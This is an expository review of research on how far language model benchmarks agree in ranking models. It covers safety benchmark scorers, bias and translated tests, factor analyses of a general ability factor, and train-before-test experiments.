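Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, chose five benchmarks that should have more in common because they all take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers. They ranked 13 open models within each category, then compared the average ρ for the same category on different benchmarks with the average ρ for different categories on the same benchmark. If the categories mean the same thing on every benchmark, the same-category average should be higher.

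| Category of harm | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Illegal activity | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Four of the ten categories pass, none by more than 0.03, a margin too small to mean much with 13 models. The large differences between categories are more informative. Benchmarks agree well about which models help with fraud but poorly about which ones threaten privacy. The researchers read the prompts that caused the most disagreement and found many borderline cases, such as a request to explain how data breaches can expose private information. Some scoring rules count any substantial explanation as harmful, while others count only usable instructions.

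### The effect of format and scoring

To see how much the scoring rules matter, Khan and Hadfield-Menell split each benchmark into its prompts and its scorer, a second language model that judges the replies by a set of criteria. They then had every scorer judge the same replies to each set of prompts.

The scorers differ greatly in strictness. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the benchmark's own scorer labeled 97% of replies unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer labeled about 12% unsafe. Changing the scorer generally moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), but this was true of only eight of the 13 models, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

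A stricter scorer doesn't necessarily change the ranking, since it may lower every model's score equally. The safest and least safe models hardly changed rank. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models modified to stop them refusing were always among the four least safe. Models in the middle moved most, and one finance model's rank varied across nine positions depending on the prompts and scorer.

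Even the wording of the scorer's instructions can change how a benchmark ranks models. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models using 12 versions of the instructions. The rankings had an average τ of 0.89, and nearly all the reversals were among middle-ranked models. A buyer can probably rely on any of these benchmarks to identify a very unsafe model, but not to choose between two ordinary ones.

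Desai and colleagues looked at format more broadly, using the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They distinguished three formats, which were multiple choice, written answers that must match a reference exactly, and written answers that a language model judges. They then estimated how well a shared format and a shared concept each predict the correlation between two benchmarks, holding the other constant. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks judged by a language model and all others, the coefficient rose to 0.526 for format and fell to about zero for concept.

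The second result is weaker than it looks. All but one of the refusal benchmarks in this group use a language model as judge, and none of the other benchmarks do. Comparing judged benchmarks with the rest is therefore almost the same as comparing refusal with capability, so the result may reflect the difference between those concepts rather than the use of a judge.

The exception is a multiple-choice version of a refusal benchmark, SGBench. It ranks models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests, which suggests that format matters. But when the researchers analysed individual questions, assuming separate abilities for SGBench and the law school admission test still predicted the results noticeably better than assuming a shared one. The figures of 0.275 and 0.138 are more convincing because reasoning benchmarks come in both multiple-choice and exact-match forms.

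Bias benchmarks provide clearer evidence, because several of them give separate scores for gender and race. If they all measured gender bias as a single trait, the gender scores from two benchmarks should agree better than the gender and race scores from one benchmark. Instead, the average ρ between scores for different groups on the same benchmark is 0.72 higher than the average between scores for the same group on different benchmarks.

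Differences in scoring can make nearly identical tasks rank models differently. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) compared two pairs of very similar tasks from the cybersecurity benchmarks CTI-Bench and AthenaBench. Across ten models, τ-b was 0.29 for one pair and 0.24 for the other. Two unrelated rankings of ten models would often agree that well. The main causes were differences in whether tasks gave partial credit and whether they accepted alternative names for the same thing.

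### A bias test that ranks models like a reasoning test

BBQ is a popular test of social bias, but it ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that assumes men are stronger may answer "John", but so may an unbiased model that misreads the text. A model can therefore improve its accuracy on BBQ just by getting better at reasoning.

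Desai and colleagues compared BBQ's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks to its average correlation with other bias benchmarks, ignoring the sign of each correlation. The average was 0.15 higher for reasoning (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). As a check, they applied the same method to OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, and found that it correlated clearly more strongly with benchmarks that share its label than with those under any capability label they tried.

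The difference of 0.15 arises partly because bias benchmarks agree so little with each other that even a modest correlation with reasoning would exceed BBQ's correlation with them. It also applies only to BBQ's accuracy score, not its separate bias score. But developers usually report accuracy, and Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was the only bias result in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Someone who uses this score to find the fairest model may just be choosing the one that reasons best.

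### Checking zero-shot rankings against few-shot ones

Desai and colleagues also compared some of their rankings with HELM, a large collection of published benchmark results from Stanford University. HELM uses few-shot prompts and temperature 0. The two projects shared 14 benchmarks and three models. The average ρ between their rankings was 0.74 on ten of the benchmarks and 0.25 on the other four.

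The researchers excluded these four benchmarks for format problems. All four require short written answers that match a reference exactly. With no examples to imitate, many models began their replies with an explanation and reached the length limit before giving the answer. On Dyck, which tests whether a model can close brackets correctly, Llama 2 70B produced no scorable answers.

Some instructions were also faulty. The bAbI prompt asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed a two-word answer, such as the route "west north". Forty-seven of the models got all 52 wrong.

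The gap between 0.74 and 0.25 doesn't reliably measure how much zero-shot prompting changes rankings. The researchers picked the four benchmarks because their order differed from HELM's, so a low figure was inevitable. With three models and no ties, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and two random orders are identical one time in six. The models also differed slightly, since HELM tested the base versions of two Llama 2 models and Desai and colleagues tested the chat versions.

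The 0.74 average is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because four of the ten benchmarks in that group had written answers and the researchers kept those four because they reproduced HELM's order. The average for the six multiple-choice benchmarks must therefore be only about 0.6. The comparison shows that a zero-shot ranking can depend on whether models give their answers in the expected form, but it's too small to show how often this happens.

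### Translated tests

Developers often test models in languages other than English by translating an English benchmark, usually MMLU. A translation should be a good substitute for a test written in the language if both measure the same knowledge. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared seven native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages with machine translations of MMLU, using 29 instruction-tuned models. The figures for flipped pairs are again estimates.

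| Native test | τ-b with translated MMLU | Flipped pairs in 100 | Top 3 models in common | Top 5 models in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams (Skolprov) | 0.89 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Estonian school exams (Exam-ET) | 0.88 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Lithuanian exam questions (INCLUDE) | 0.87 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz (NRK-Quiz) | 0.85 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
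| Danish citizenship tests | 0.82 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Estonian exam questions (INCLUDE) | 0.72 | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Facts about Sweden (SwedishFacts) | 0.51 | 25 | 1 | 3 |

Most of these values are high, partly because the models range from 0.4 to 123 billion parameters. To allow for this, Thellmann and colleagues first predicted each native score from the model's size and its reading comprehension in the language. They then checked whether adding the translated MMLU score improved the prediction.

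For Skolprov, it raised the share of variance explained from 86% to 98%. For the Danish citizenship tests, the share rose only from 95% to 96%, so the τ-b of 0.82 mostly reflects large, fluent models doing well on both tests. For SwedishFacts, the improvement was not statistically significant.

A translated test seems to agree best with a native test that covers similar school and university subjects. Agreement can still be high when the native test has local content. Most of the Norwegian quiz questions depend on cultural or regional knowledge, and τ-b is still 0.85. SwedishFacts is the only one of the seven that requires written answers, as the outlier NQ-Open does, so it's unclear whether its disagreement with MMLU comes from the Swedish content or the format.

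A high τ-b doesn't guarantee agreement about the best models either. Skolprov and translated MMLU have the same top five models, but only one model is in the top three on both. A buyer could safely use translated MMLU to draw up a shortlist of five for Swedish exam questions, but would need the native test to choose among them.

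## Factor analyses: evidence that one general ability drives most scores

The evidence so far has mostly shown benchmarks disagreeing. Other research also analyzes the scores of many models on many benchmarks, but reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that benchmarks largely agree because a single general factor accounts for most of the variation in their scores.

The idea of one general ability comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that all the tests draw on one general intelligence. Researchers now apply the methods that grew out of his work to language models, treating the models as test-takers and the benchmarks as tests.

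### Principal components and factor analysis

Both of the usual methods start from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The researcher standardises each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of 1 on any benchmark then means one standard deviation above the average model, and every column has a variance of 1.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. With p benchmarks and standardised scores z₁ to zₚ, the first component is

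w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₚzₚ

The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give more variance. If the same models do well on every benchmark, the weights come out nearly equal and the component is close to a plain average score. Researchers usually report the component's share of the total variance. When every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, that share is

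share = (1 + (p − 1)r) / p

Three benchmarks that all correlate at 0.7 therefore give (1 + 1.4)/3, or 80%. The figure means little with very few benchmarks, since even two uncorrelated ones give 50%.

Factor analysis begins with an assumption about where scores come from. In the simplest version, a model's score on benchmark j is

zⱼ = aⱼg + eⱼ

where g is the model's general ability and aⱼ, the loading, says how strongly the benchmark depends on it. The term eⱼ covers everything specific to that benchmark, including any special skill it needs, its answer format and plain chance. The correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, and aⱼ² is the share of a benchmark's variance that comes from g. For the three benchmarks that correlate at 0.7, each loading is √0.7, so g explains 70% of the variance.

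Principal component analysis gave 80% for the same data because it doesn't separate out e, so the component includes some of that benchmark-specific variation. Some studies report a third figure, the first factor's share of common variance, the variance that all the factors explain together. This figure tends to be higher than the share of all variance because its total excludes e.

The researcher also has to decide how many factors to keep. A common rule is parallel analysis, in which the researcher keeps only the factors that explain more variance than the corresponding factors from tables of random numbers the same size as the score table.

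### One factor or several

In the first study to apply factor analysis to language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Their scores came from HELM, Stanford's collection of few-shot results. Ryan Kearns notes in the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the three-factor model fitted the data less well than psychologists normally accept, which is unsurprising with only 29 models. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, so a more general ability could underlie the three factors.

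Larger samples gave a general factor more support. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took 3,862 models from Hugging Face and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Scores on all 12 tests correlated positively with one another, from 0.35 to 0.99, averaging 0.73, compared with the usual average of 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests. The researchers had expected four distinct abilities underneath a general one, but that structure gave no usable solution. They settled on a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance and a much weaker factor for reading and knowledge.

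Some of this agreement comes from the choice of tests. Nine of the 12 consist of MMLU questions, so they share a source and a multiple-choice format. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that a narrow set of tests may inflate the general factor. The average correlation was only 0.63 among the six shortest tests, probably because chance affects scores more on short tests.

Other samples give first components or factors of a similar size:

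- Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, whose 2024 work Kearns also reviews, found a first component of about 80% for 77 models on seven benchmarks.
- Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one factor that explained 75% of the variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks.
- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a first component of 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. The models run from Llama 2 to DeepSeek R1, so they differ greatly in strength.
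- For the 61 zero-shot models on 24 benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues found a first component of 70%, which rises when every model first trains on the task.

The number of factors is much less certain than the existence of a large first one. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles. One factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, although parallel analysis kept five. Kearns then rescaled the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for the way accuracy levels off near 100%. The dominant factor disappeared, and three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. This happened even without model size in the analysis, so the rescaling seems to be the cause. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied a similar rescaling to other data and got the opposite result, with the first factor's share rising from 74.5% to 91.8%.

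Developers often build many models from one base model, and factor analyses also give different results when researchers account for this. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* controls for the base model in scores for over 1,500 models on six benchmarks. It finds three linked factors, which run from general problem-solving through instruction-following to mathematical reasoning.

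### What the general factor might be

A general factor is a statistical summary and need not correspond to any single ability inside a model. Krakauer points out that the same pattern could come from a shared way of working, shared training text, or later models being better at everything.

Model size explains some of the agreement between tasks, but much of it remains among models of equal size. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, general ability had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of parameters, and it rose most steeply up to about 10 billion. To test how much size could explain, Kearns predicted each task score from model size and then correlated the prediction errors between tasks. The average ρ between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative.

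Developers of the leading models rarely publish their size, so Zhu used release date instead. The data came from a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests every model the same way. The leaderboard lists configurations, so one model can appear several times with different reasoning settings. In the snapshot, 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test professional work or tool use, and the rest cover science, coding, long documents and instruction-following. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average ρ of 0.79. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept only one factor.

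Two benchmarks could correlate just because newer models do better on both. To remove this effect, Zhu fitted a straight line predicting each benchmark's score from release date, then analyzed the differences between the actual and predicted scores. In the factor analysis of these differences, the first factor's share of common variance was 59.6%, down from 74.5%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 points, so the data are compatible with no drop. With only one configuration per base model, the drop was larger, at 24 points.

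Release date therefore probably explains part of the general factor, though how much is very uncertain. Adjusting for release date also removes real progress, since newer models usually are better. The adjustment matters most to a buyer whose candidates all came out in the same few months, because the trend over time doesn't help choose between them.

Krakauer's results by period are limited evidence that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance for models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% for models released after September 2024, when developers began to specialise in step-by-step reasoning. The later group contains only four models, and random scores for four models on four benchmarks would put roughly 60% of the variance on the first component. Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 shows no such drop.

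### Whether one score is enough

If one factor explained everything that benchmarks have in common, a buyer could replace a dozen scores with their average. Zhu tested this on the four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, hiding one at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, using either their average or three factors. Zhu estimated the factors and the prediction rule on four-fifths of the configurations and checked the predictions on the remaining fifth.

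The average alone explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), where 1 is the variance of a standardised benchmark. The reduction was slightly larger, 0.048, for the eight other benchmarks. Linear methods predicted better with the three factors, while methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, predicted better with the average.

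This result is compatible with parallel analysis keeping one factor, because in a sample of 96 a second factor has to be fairly large to stand out from random data, but a smaller one can still improve predictions. The practical gain is modest. Even with three factors, the typical error was 0.43 standard deviations, enough to reverse the order of many pairs of models with close scores.

A general factor also describes only the benchmarks in the table. Haznitrama and colleagues gave up to ten models a set of visual pattern puzzles adapted from a human intelligence test. The models' scores barely correlated (0.09) with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. The sample is tiny, but a buyer whose task involves pictures shouldn't assume that an average of mostly text benchmarks covers it.

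### The same agreement in different units

The first component of 70% and the average τ of 0.52 both describe the same 61 models on the same 24 benchmarks, so they can't contradict each other. They sound contradictory because they are in different units. When two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, the ordinary correlation r and Kendall's τ are related by

r = sin(πτ/2)

A τ of 0.52 corresponds to an r of about 0.73, the same average correlation that Ilić and Gignac treated as evidence of a strong general factor. If all 24 benchmarks were equally correlated, a first component explaining 70% of the variance would imply a similar r of about 0.69.

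The table converts the average correlations in several studies to τ and to flipped pairs. Where a study reports Spearman's ρ, the conversion first computes r = 2 sin(πρ/6), which also assumes normal scores. Only the τ for Zhang and colleagues was measured directly.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Average correlation | τ | Flipped pairs in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | ρ = 0.79 | 0.59 | 20 |
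| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | r = 0.73 | 0.52 | 24 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 61 | 24 | τ = 0.52 | 0.52 | 24 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | ρ = 0.64 | 0.46 | 27 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | r = 0.56 | 0.38 | 31 |

The zero-shot study's result falls in the middle of those from studies that found large general factors, so much of the apparent dispute comes from using different units. A correlation of 0.73 describes about the same amount of agreement as 24 flipped pairs in 100, although the correlation sounds better. Even a correlation of 0.9 would leave 14 flipped pairs in 100.

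The conversion is only approximate, especially for averages. Suppose one pair of benchmarks has a τ of 0.86 and another has 0.18. Their average is 0.52, which converts to 0.73, but converting each value first gives 0.98 and 0.28, which average 0.63. The error is usually smaller, because most pairs have τ values closer together than these. Real scores are also not quite normally distributed. On the hardest benchmarks in Zhu's data, for example, most models score close to zero.

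*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) provides a check on real data. Across many pairs of benchmarks and selections of models, the ordinary correlation was close to 0.86τ + 0.21, which gives 0.66 instead of 0.73 for a τ of 0.52. The values of τ in the table could therefore easily be off by several hundredths, but not by enough to separate the two groups of studies.

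### Why agreement falls on a shortlist

A strong general factor is good at separating weak models from strong ones. It helps much less with a shortlist, and the one-factor model shows why. Suppose that every benchmark depends on general ability to the same degree, so that a standardised score is

z = √r · g + √(1 − r) · e

Here g and e each have a standard deviation of 1, and e is independent for each benchmark. Any two benchmarks then correlate at r, because they share only g.

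Now the buyer drops the obviously unsuitable models, and the standard deviation of general ability among the rest shrinks to a fraction u of what it was. The variance that comes from g falls from r to ru². The benchmark-specific variance stays at 1 − r, because models of similar general ability can still differ in special skills, in how they handle a format and in luck. The new correlation is the shared variance divided by the total:

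r′ = ru² / (ru² + 1 − r)

With r = 0.73, agreement falls quickly as the list narrows.

| Spread of general ability (u) | Correlation (r′) | τ | Flipped pairs in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all models) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 24 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 37 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 45 |

The benchmarks are the same in every row, and only the list of models changes. If a buyer's list has half the spread in general ability, the number of flipped pairs rises from 24 in 100 to about 37. The τ of 0.19 for zero-shot models with 7 to 8 billion parameters would correspond to a u of about 0.4, which is plausible for models so close in size.

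This statistical model is a simplification. Versions of the same language model probably share strengths on particular benchmarks as well as general ability, so a shortlist of them also has less benchmark-specific variance, and agreement falls less than the table suggests.

Perlitz and colleagues, in a study also published as *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, found the same pattern in published results for more than 200 models on over 40 benchmarks. They calculated τ for groups of models chosen at random and for groups adjacent in rank. Agreement was lower for the adjacent models, and the difference grew as the groups got smaller. Agreement also fell substantially for groups nearer the top of the ranking, and benchmarks almost never agreed on the best three models.

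Developers of new benchmarks often cite agreement with an established benchmark as evidence of quality, but including models of widely different ability can inflate that agreement. Perlitz and colleagues therefore recommend reporting τ separately for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models.

Small groups of models also make the estimate unstable. Perlitz and colleagues compared Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, with MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and found that agreement ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models they included. They advise using at least ten models, chosen at random.

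The choice of comparison benchmark makes a similar difference. Across 20 randomly chosen models, Chatbot Arena had a τ of 0.87 with MT-Bench but only 0.36 with Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines six academic tests. The average τ across all 21 pairs of the seven benchmarks compared was 0.71, well above the zero-shot average of 0.52. This may be because several of the seven combine many different tasks, which cancels out some of the task-specific variation.

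### How large a lead has to be

The one-factor model also gives a rough idea of when a lead on one benchmark should carry over to another. If model A leads model B by d standard deviations on the first benchmark, the chance that A also leads on the second is

Φ( rd / √(2(1 − r²)) )

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the normal distribution. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the standard deviation of test scores averaged 20 percentage points. With r = 0.73, a lead of 5 points would carry over about 57% of the time, a lead of 10 points about 65%, and a lead of 40 points about 93%. A lead of 5 points can easily be statistically significant on a long test and still say little about the next benchmark.

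The distance between models has the same effect within a single benchmark. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) uses results for hundreds of models to compare rankings from small subsets of a benchmark's questions with rankings from the whole benchmark. A subset ranks two models in the same order as the full benchmark more often when their scores are further apart.

Benchmarks disagree about the models on a shortlist partly because their rankings are unreliable. Perlitz and colleagues point out that a benchmark that can't consistently separate its own top three models can't be expected to agree with another benchmark about them. Adding questions would reduce this kind of disagreement, but not disagreement caused by answer formats or by skills that only one of the benchmarks tests.

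## Experiments that change how models are prepared or prompted

Correlations can't show why two benchmarks disagree, because models with different training data also differ in size, design and age, and any of these could change their order. Researchers can separate the causes better with an experiment in which they change one thing for every model, such as its preparation or the wording of the questions, and check whether the rankings become more similar.

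### Training on the test task

Task familiarity is the main suspected cause. A developer who expects buyers to look at multiple-choice scores has reason to put multiple-choice questions into the training data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task", a term they apply to any use of knowledge about the tests during training. For example, the developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 mixed instructions and answers into their base models' training text. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of training text partly by testing candidates on benchmarks.

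Leaked test answers are a different problem. If the question about the gas that plants take in appears in a model's training data with its answer, the model may get that question right from memory, but the leak doesn't help it with the next one. A model that has instead seen thousands of other questions with options labelled A to D has learned what such a question asks for, and will probably do better on every question in the test. Deleting the test questions from the training data would not remove this advantage, because it doesn't come from having seen them.

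To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K, with five solved examples in each prompt. They divided the models at November 2023, because technical reports began to mention these practices at about that time, and fitted the equation

accuracy = chance + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

C is the computation used to train the model, and c marks the level of computation below which models only guess. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models trained with the same amount of computation. The lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

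The researchers then gave every model the same extra training: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing on MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more than newer ones, which had apparently already had most of this preparation. The researchers also created a similar lead by training copies of the older models on the task data. These copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and further training of both sets erased the difference.

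Changing only the answer format can create or nearly remove newer models' lead, so the lead is unlikely to come from memorising leaked answers or knowing more. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally score a model by the probability it gives to the text of each answer, and in this format newer models did no better than older ones for the same computation. When the researchers listed the same answers as options A to D and asked for a letter, newer models led by 12 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. On MMLU, the newer models' lead almost disappeared when the lettered options were removed.

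Preparation can be specific to a question format. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, the same extra training cut the newer models' lead only from 3.6 points to 2.4. The training questions mostly had four options, so the models had little practice with the letters E to J. When the researchers removed six wrong options from every question, leaving four, training reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, and the remaining lead was no longer statistically significant.

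Preparing models equally also changes their rankings. On MMLU, it moved models by 4.8 places on average and by as many as 16. Unequal preparation can therefore distort the ranking on a single benchmark. But it might distort the rankings on other benchmarks in a similar way, in which case it wouldn't make the benchmarks disagree. Testing whether it does requires many benchmarks.

### Train-before-test, step by step

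Zhang and colleagues ran that test on the 61 models and 24 benchmarks from their zero-shot baseline. They call the method train-before-test. For each model and each benchmark, they did the following:

1. They took up to 50,000 of the benchmark's training questions, and up to 1,000 others for validation. If the benchmark had no validation set, they used a fifth of the training questions.
2. They trained the model for five epochs, or passes through the training questions. They did this separately at three learning rates, which set how much the model changes at each step.
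3. They tried the saved versions, or checkpoints, on the validation questions and kept the best.
4. They ran that checkpoint on the benchmark's test questions with a zero-shot prompt.

The researchers trained two versions of each instruction-tuned model, one with the chat template and one without, and again used the validation questions to choose between them. In the rare cases where training didn't help, mostly with models under 500 million parameters, they used the original score. The experiment took over 4,000 training runs and produced 1,464 trained models.

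Adjusting every parameter of every model would have needed a lot of memory. The researchers therefore used low-rank adapters, which leave the original parameters alone and train a small correction. If W is one of the model's tables of parameters, the model uses

W′ = W + (s/k) · BA

where B is a tall, narrow table with k columns and A is a short, wide one with k rows. Zhang and colleagues set k to 8 and the scaling constant s to 32. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 66,000. Training adjusts only B and A. Such a small correction may be enough to teach a model the form of a task, but some models may need more to reach their best performance.

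### How the rankings change

Giving the models equal preparation through training raised the average τ between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76. Switching benchmarks now reverses the order of about 12 in every 100 pairs of models, instead of 24. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The table shows the two exceptions and some of the pairs from the zero-shot results.

| Pair of benchmarks | τ zero-shot | τ after training | Flipped pairs in 100, zero-shot | Flipped pairs in 100, after training |
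|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open and WiC | −0.11 | 0.68 | 56 | 16 |
| MRPC and QQP | 0.38 | 0.76 | 31 | 12 |
| NQ-Open and ARC-Challenge | 0.43 | 0.79 | 29 | 11 |
| GSM8K and MathQA | 0.55 | 0.84 | 23 | 8 |
| MedMCQA and HeadQA | 0.62 | 0.80 | 19 | 10 |
| ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge | 0.86 | 0.90 | 7 | 5 |
| MathQA and Social-IQA | 0.74 | 0.67 | 13 | 17 |
| CommonsenseQA and Social-IQA | 0.72 | 0.59 | 14 | 21 |

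Training raised agreement most for the benchmarks that had disagreed most with the others. NQ-Open's average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74, so its ranking is no longer unusual. The test questions were the same before and after training, so its unusual zero-shot ranking must have come mostly from how well each model handled the task as presented.

After training, the two mathematics tests rank models more similarly, as their shared subject would suggest. Under direct evaluation, 15 other benchmarks agreed with MathQA more closely than GSM8K did. After training, only CommonsenseQA does, and by just 0.01. GSM8K still requires written answers and MathQA is still multiple choice, but a model trained on both formats loses fewer points because of either one.

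In general, though, a shared subject matters even less once models have trained on each test's task. By the published category averages, two benchmarks from the same category then agree at about 0.77 and two from different categories at about 0.75, compared with 0.57 and 0.50 under direct evaluation. If every candidate has had this training, a buyer can learn nearly as much about how they rank from an unrelated benchmark as from a related one.

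Chance doesn't explain the improvement. Average agreement still rises from 0.58 to 0.77 when statistically insignificant differences are counted as ties. It rises from 0.51 to 0.80 on the ten benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions.

In the factor analysis, the first component's share of the variance in scores rises from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% for the Qwen models alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single quantity, which they call model potential, dominates the scores once preparation is equal. They suggest that some of the smaller components in direct evaluation, which other researchers have interpreted as separate skills, may reflect differences in exposure to the tasks.

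### Five examples in the prompt

Training on thousands of questions may teach a model facts and methods as well as the form of the task. Five solved examples in the prompt don't change the model's parameters and can hardly teach it medicine or grammar, but they do show what an answer should look like.

The average τ rises to 0.61 with five examples, which closes over a third of the gap between the zero-shot average and the average after training. The table gives each benchmark's average agreement with the other 23.

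| Benchmark | Zero-shot | Five-shot | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| CoLA | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| WiC | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| QQP | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| MRPC | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| ANLI | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| SciQ | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| All 24 benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

Adding examples raises agreement with other tests most where the question alone leaves the model the most to guess about the task. NQ-Open requires a short answer, but its questions don't specify this, and CoLA, WiC and QQP all require one of two judgements about sentences. SciQ's science questions are easier to understand without examples, and adding them barely changes the test's agreement with others. MRPC doesn't fit this pattern, because its task is almost the same as QQP's but its agreement rises by only 0.05.

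Zhang and colleagues see examples in the prompt as a weaker form of the same preparation. Training produces better agreement than five examples for 89% of benchmark pairs. But five examples are much cheaper for a buyer than training, and they work with models the buyer can't train.

### How much familiarity explains

There is strong evidence that unequal familiarity causes many of the conflicts. Agreement rises step by step as models get more of the same preparation, and it rises most for the benchmarks that agreed least with the others. But train-before-test also teaches some subject matter, and it raises the scores of weak models that had been near chance, where their order was random. This rise from chance probably occurred in the Pythia models, whose rankings agreed much more across benchmarks after training.

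The shared training might also create agreement artificially, for instance if it made every benchmark measure how well a model responds to one training recipe. Zhang and colleagues checked this using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. They used Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and abstracts of scientific papers, all from 2025, so that no model could have seen them in training. They ranked the base models by perplexity before any task training and compared this order with the benchmark rankings after training, finding an average τ of 0.78. The benchmark rankings therefore match an order that existed before the task training, so their agreement is unlikely to be an artefact of the recipe.

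The comparison doesn't establish what that order represents. The base models differ enormously in size, and bigger models with more training usually predict text better and score higher. The first component after training also rises with the computation that went into each model. Train-before-test may therefore mostly rank the models by scale, an order a buyer could have guessed from their sizes and training data.

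Results for models of similar size support this reading.

| Parameters (billions) | τ zero-shot | τ after training | Flipped pairs in 100, zero-shot | Flipped pairs in 100, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 31 | 18 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 24 | 22 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 28 | 15 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 33 | 29 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 41 | 36 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 43 | 29 |
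| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 | 24 | 12 |

Agreement improves in every group, but among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters it reaches only 0.28. Unequal familiarity can't be the main cause of the disagreement in that group unless the training was far too light to remove it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement that remains across the whole study to incomplete adaptation or measurement noise.

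Comparisons between the group's four base models and their instruction-tuned versions explain only a little of the disagreement. Even if every benchmark ordered each of these four pairs at random, they would account for only about two of the ten or so flips among the group's 28 pairs. The other flips involve models from different generations or developers, which may have different strengths or may be too close for these tests to separate. The published averages aren't enough to tell which.

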